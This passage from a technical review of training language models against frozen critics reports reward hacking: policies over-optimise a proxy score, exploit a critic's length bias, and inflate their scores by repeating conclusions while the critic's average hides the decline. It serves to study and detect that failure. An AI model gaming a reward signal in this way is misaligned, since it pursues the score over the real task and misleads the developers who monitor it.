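The control run also differed in both its rewards, which came from a checker, and its critic, which kept learning. Another run with rewards from a checker and a frozen critic would show which difference mattered.

The frozen critic saves compute overall only if it is reused enough. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours with the frozen critic and 388 with ordinary PPO, a saving of 107. Producing the critic took about 940 GPU-hours, so a developer would have to use it in about nine such runs to save that much. A developer who needed the earlier PPO run anyway, since it also produced the starting policy, would need fewer.

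### Over-optimising a frozen score

Policies trained for long enough against an imperfect reward usually learn to exploit its errors. The standard account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The problem was less severe when the small models had more parameters or more training data.

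A frozen value model that scores finished answers has the same weakness. Li and colleagues found that their critic gave shorter answers higher scores. When the answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. When they used the raw score as the reward in an early run, answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. Over the same period, the gap between the critic's average score and the true share of correct answers grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

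They then corrected the score for length. They sorted sample answers into ten bands by length, measured how far each band's scores were from the average for answers with the same outcome, and subtracted the difference. Four runs used different strengths of this correction, measured as its spread among answers to the same problem divided by the gap between correct and incorrect scores. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2 and PPO with checked answers peaked at 25.0.

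| Strength of the correction | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |

The run with the strongest correction did better than ordinary PPO for a while and then fell below its starting point. Its answers had begun to repeat their conclusions. The average answer stated its result 68 times, up from 1.8, and the share of answers that never finished their reasoning rose from 25 to 91 per cent. The critic's average score stayed close to the true success rate throughout, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the problem.

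Li and colleagues stopped the decline by replacing the corrected score with 1 if it was above a cut-off and 0 if it was below, so an answer that passed gained nothing from a higher score. Three runs with this reward stayed stable for 310 to 378 steps, with answer length within 13 per cent of its starting value. But the gap between the share of answers that passed and the smaller share that were correct grew from about 1 percentage point or less at the start to around 5 points by step 300. Checking a random half of the answers kept the gap to 1.3 points, so a small supply of real rewards may be a good safeguard.

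The cut-off works because these answers are either right or wrong, but it would erase differences in a graded reward. In the running example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives A0 and both B answers a reward of 1, so the policy could settle on B and lose 0.4.

Much less is known about over-optimisation when frozen values serve as the advantage, as in DVPO. The policy then has more errors to exploit, because mistakes about partial answers no longer cancel. When Huang and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.01, scores fell from 39.2 to 37.5 on Arena-Hard and from 42.6 to 41.7 on AlpacaEval 2, but rose from 7.72 to 8.50 on MT-Bench. Performance didn't collapse, but these scores come from the end of a few runs, so they can't show whether a policy peaked earlier.

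### Learning speed

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proved that even an accurate signal trains a policy slowly if its scores vary little among the answers the policy writes. Suppose a value model scores A0 at 1, the B answers at 0.99 and A1 at 0.98. It ranks every pair correctly, but at the same learning rate, the first update from the coin-tossing policy improves the expected true score about 50 times less than with the original rewards. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, so a developer who plans to reuse a frozen model should consider that it can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

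Dividing the credits by their standard deviation fixes the problem when the batch has one prompt, but may not when it has many. Li and colleagues found that differences between problems accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in their critic's values after 256 tokens, and 90 per cent after 5,120. If a trainer used those values as advantages and normalised them over the whole batch, as DVPO does, the standard deviation among answers to the same problem would be only 6 per cent of the batch's after 256 tokens and 31 per cent after 5,120. The rest would be noise, which the trainer could remove by first subtracting each prompt's average. Values may differ less between chat prompts than between mathematics problems.

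Setting λ to 1 for the policy keeps a stale value model from changing the optimum, but it can slow training. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, where the critic kept learning, the policy scored 29.4 per cent on AIME with λ = 1, 41.9 per cent with λ = 0.99 and 41.3 per cent with λ = 0.95. They attribute the difference to noise.

Li and colleagues used λ = 1 with 1,024 answers per batch and only one update on each batch. All 25 of their runs with this batch size and update count were stable. Of the runs that made several updates per batch, 23 of 29 became unstable, whether or not the answers had been checked. A developer who freezes the critic and sets λ to 1 will therefore probably need large batches.

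### Tests in order of cost

The first of these tests takes the least compute and needs no policy training. A failure in the first or second test can make a full run unnecessary.

| Test | Sign of failure | Basis in theory | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank finished answers to the same prompt | The value model's favourites score badly under the reward model | Strong, because the score at the last token fixes the objective | Li and colleagues, with a checker in place of a reward model |
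| Compare predictions for partial answers with outcomes, at several checkpoints | The error grows as the policy improves | Strong if frozen values act as advantages or weights | Li and colleagues for answers, V₀ for prompts |
| Train a control on the reward model and compare at equal KL | A lower reward-model score at the same KL | Strong | Only in part, since Li and colleagues used no KL penalty |
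| Plot answer length and KL | Length drifts, or KL rises without a gain in reward | Partial, because some length changes are improvements | Li and colleagues, for length |
| Ask an independent judge | The training score rises while the judge's falls | None, because the judge may have a different objective | Both DVPO and the frozen-critic runs |

The developer samples perhaps 16 finished answers to each prompt from the starting policy and scores them with both the reward model and the value model. The scores have to be compared among answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues' critic had an AUC of 0.96 when they pooled answers to all problems, but 0.84 among answers to the same problem, and 0.75 when they also left out answers that had hit the length limit. The pooled figure mostly reflects the critic's ability to tell hard problems from easy ones.

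Average accuracy can hide errors among the highest-scored answers, so the developer should also take the answer the value model scores highest of the 16 and look up its reward-model score. Choosing the best of 16 moves the policy by a KL of at most 1.84, so this check previews light training and takes little compute. If the chosen answers score no better than random ones, there is little point in starting the run. If the run has a KL penalty, the size of the score gaps between answers also matters. When the value model's gaps are consistently half as large as the reward model's, halving β restores the balance between the score and the penalty.

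**Partial answers.** Each finished answer in a training batch provides an outcome for all the partial answers it contains. The developer can group partial answers by predicted value and compare each group's average outcome with the prediction. In the running example, if the policy has learned to write 0 after A nine times in ten, outcomes after A would average 0.9, while the frozen model predicts 0.5. Such a gap matters most when the frozen values are used as advantages.

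This test needs repeating during training. Li and colleagues rescored answers from different stages of their stable runs and found no significant decline in AUC over 310 steps. But they calculated AUC across all problems together, and by that measure their critic scored 0.96 after only 256 tokens, when it could hardly tell attempts at the same problem apart. A stable pooled AUC is therefore weak evidence that a critic still ranks attempts at the same problem well. The best cut-off moved between 0.33 and 0.64 during these runs, so a model can keep ranking answers well while its scores drift.

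The partial answers should also come from the real training conditions. Li and colleagues tested a 1,024-token limit in two ways. When they cut long answers at that point, the critic explained 55 per cent of the variance in the eventual outcomes. When the policy had to stop at 1,024 tokens, the critic did worse than a constant guess, probably because it had learned to predict success for answers with room to finish. A policy trained under that limit solved 19.3 per cent of training problems instead of 5.5, but its accuracy with a normal limit fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent.

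The control run uses the original reward model, with the same starting policy, prompts and number of updates as the run that uses the value model. The developer saves checkpoints from both runs, measures each checkpoint's KL from the reference policy, and scores fresh answers from each with the original reward model. The developer then plots score against KL, because equal KL coefficients can mean different penalties in the two runs. In the running example with β = 0.1, the plot would show that the policy built on the reference policy's ordinary values scored 0.71 at a KL where 0.80 was possible.

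One run of each kind isn't enough to detect small differences. Li and colleagues repeated their frozen-critic run three times with the same recorded seed settings, and final accuracy on AIME 2026 was 20.0, 23.8 and 20.0 per cent.

Length and KL curves take almost no effort to log and can reveal a problem early. Shorter answers may mean that the value model has a length bias, and longer ones may mean that the training loop rewards every extra token. But length alone is a rough guide. In the run that peaked at 29.2, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of times an answer restated its result (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). Reading a few dozen answers from each checkpoint would have shown the repetition.

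The judge that scores the trained policy's answers should not share a source with the training signal. DVPO's benchmarks are weak in this respect because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 models also judged the final answers. A flaw in how GPT-4 rates answers would raise both the training score and the benchmark score. Human raters and programs that check answers avoid this problem.

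Interpreting the judge's scores requires comparing them with the control run's. If the new policy scores lower than the control under the old reward model but higher with the judge, the swap has changed the objective, perhaps for the better. If the new policy matches the control under the old reward model and both score badly with the judge, the swap has preserved the objective and the problem lies in the reward model.
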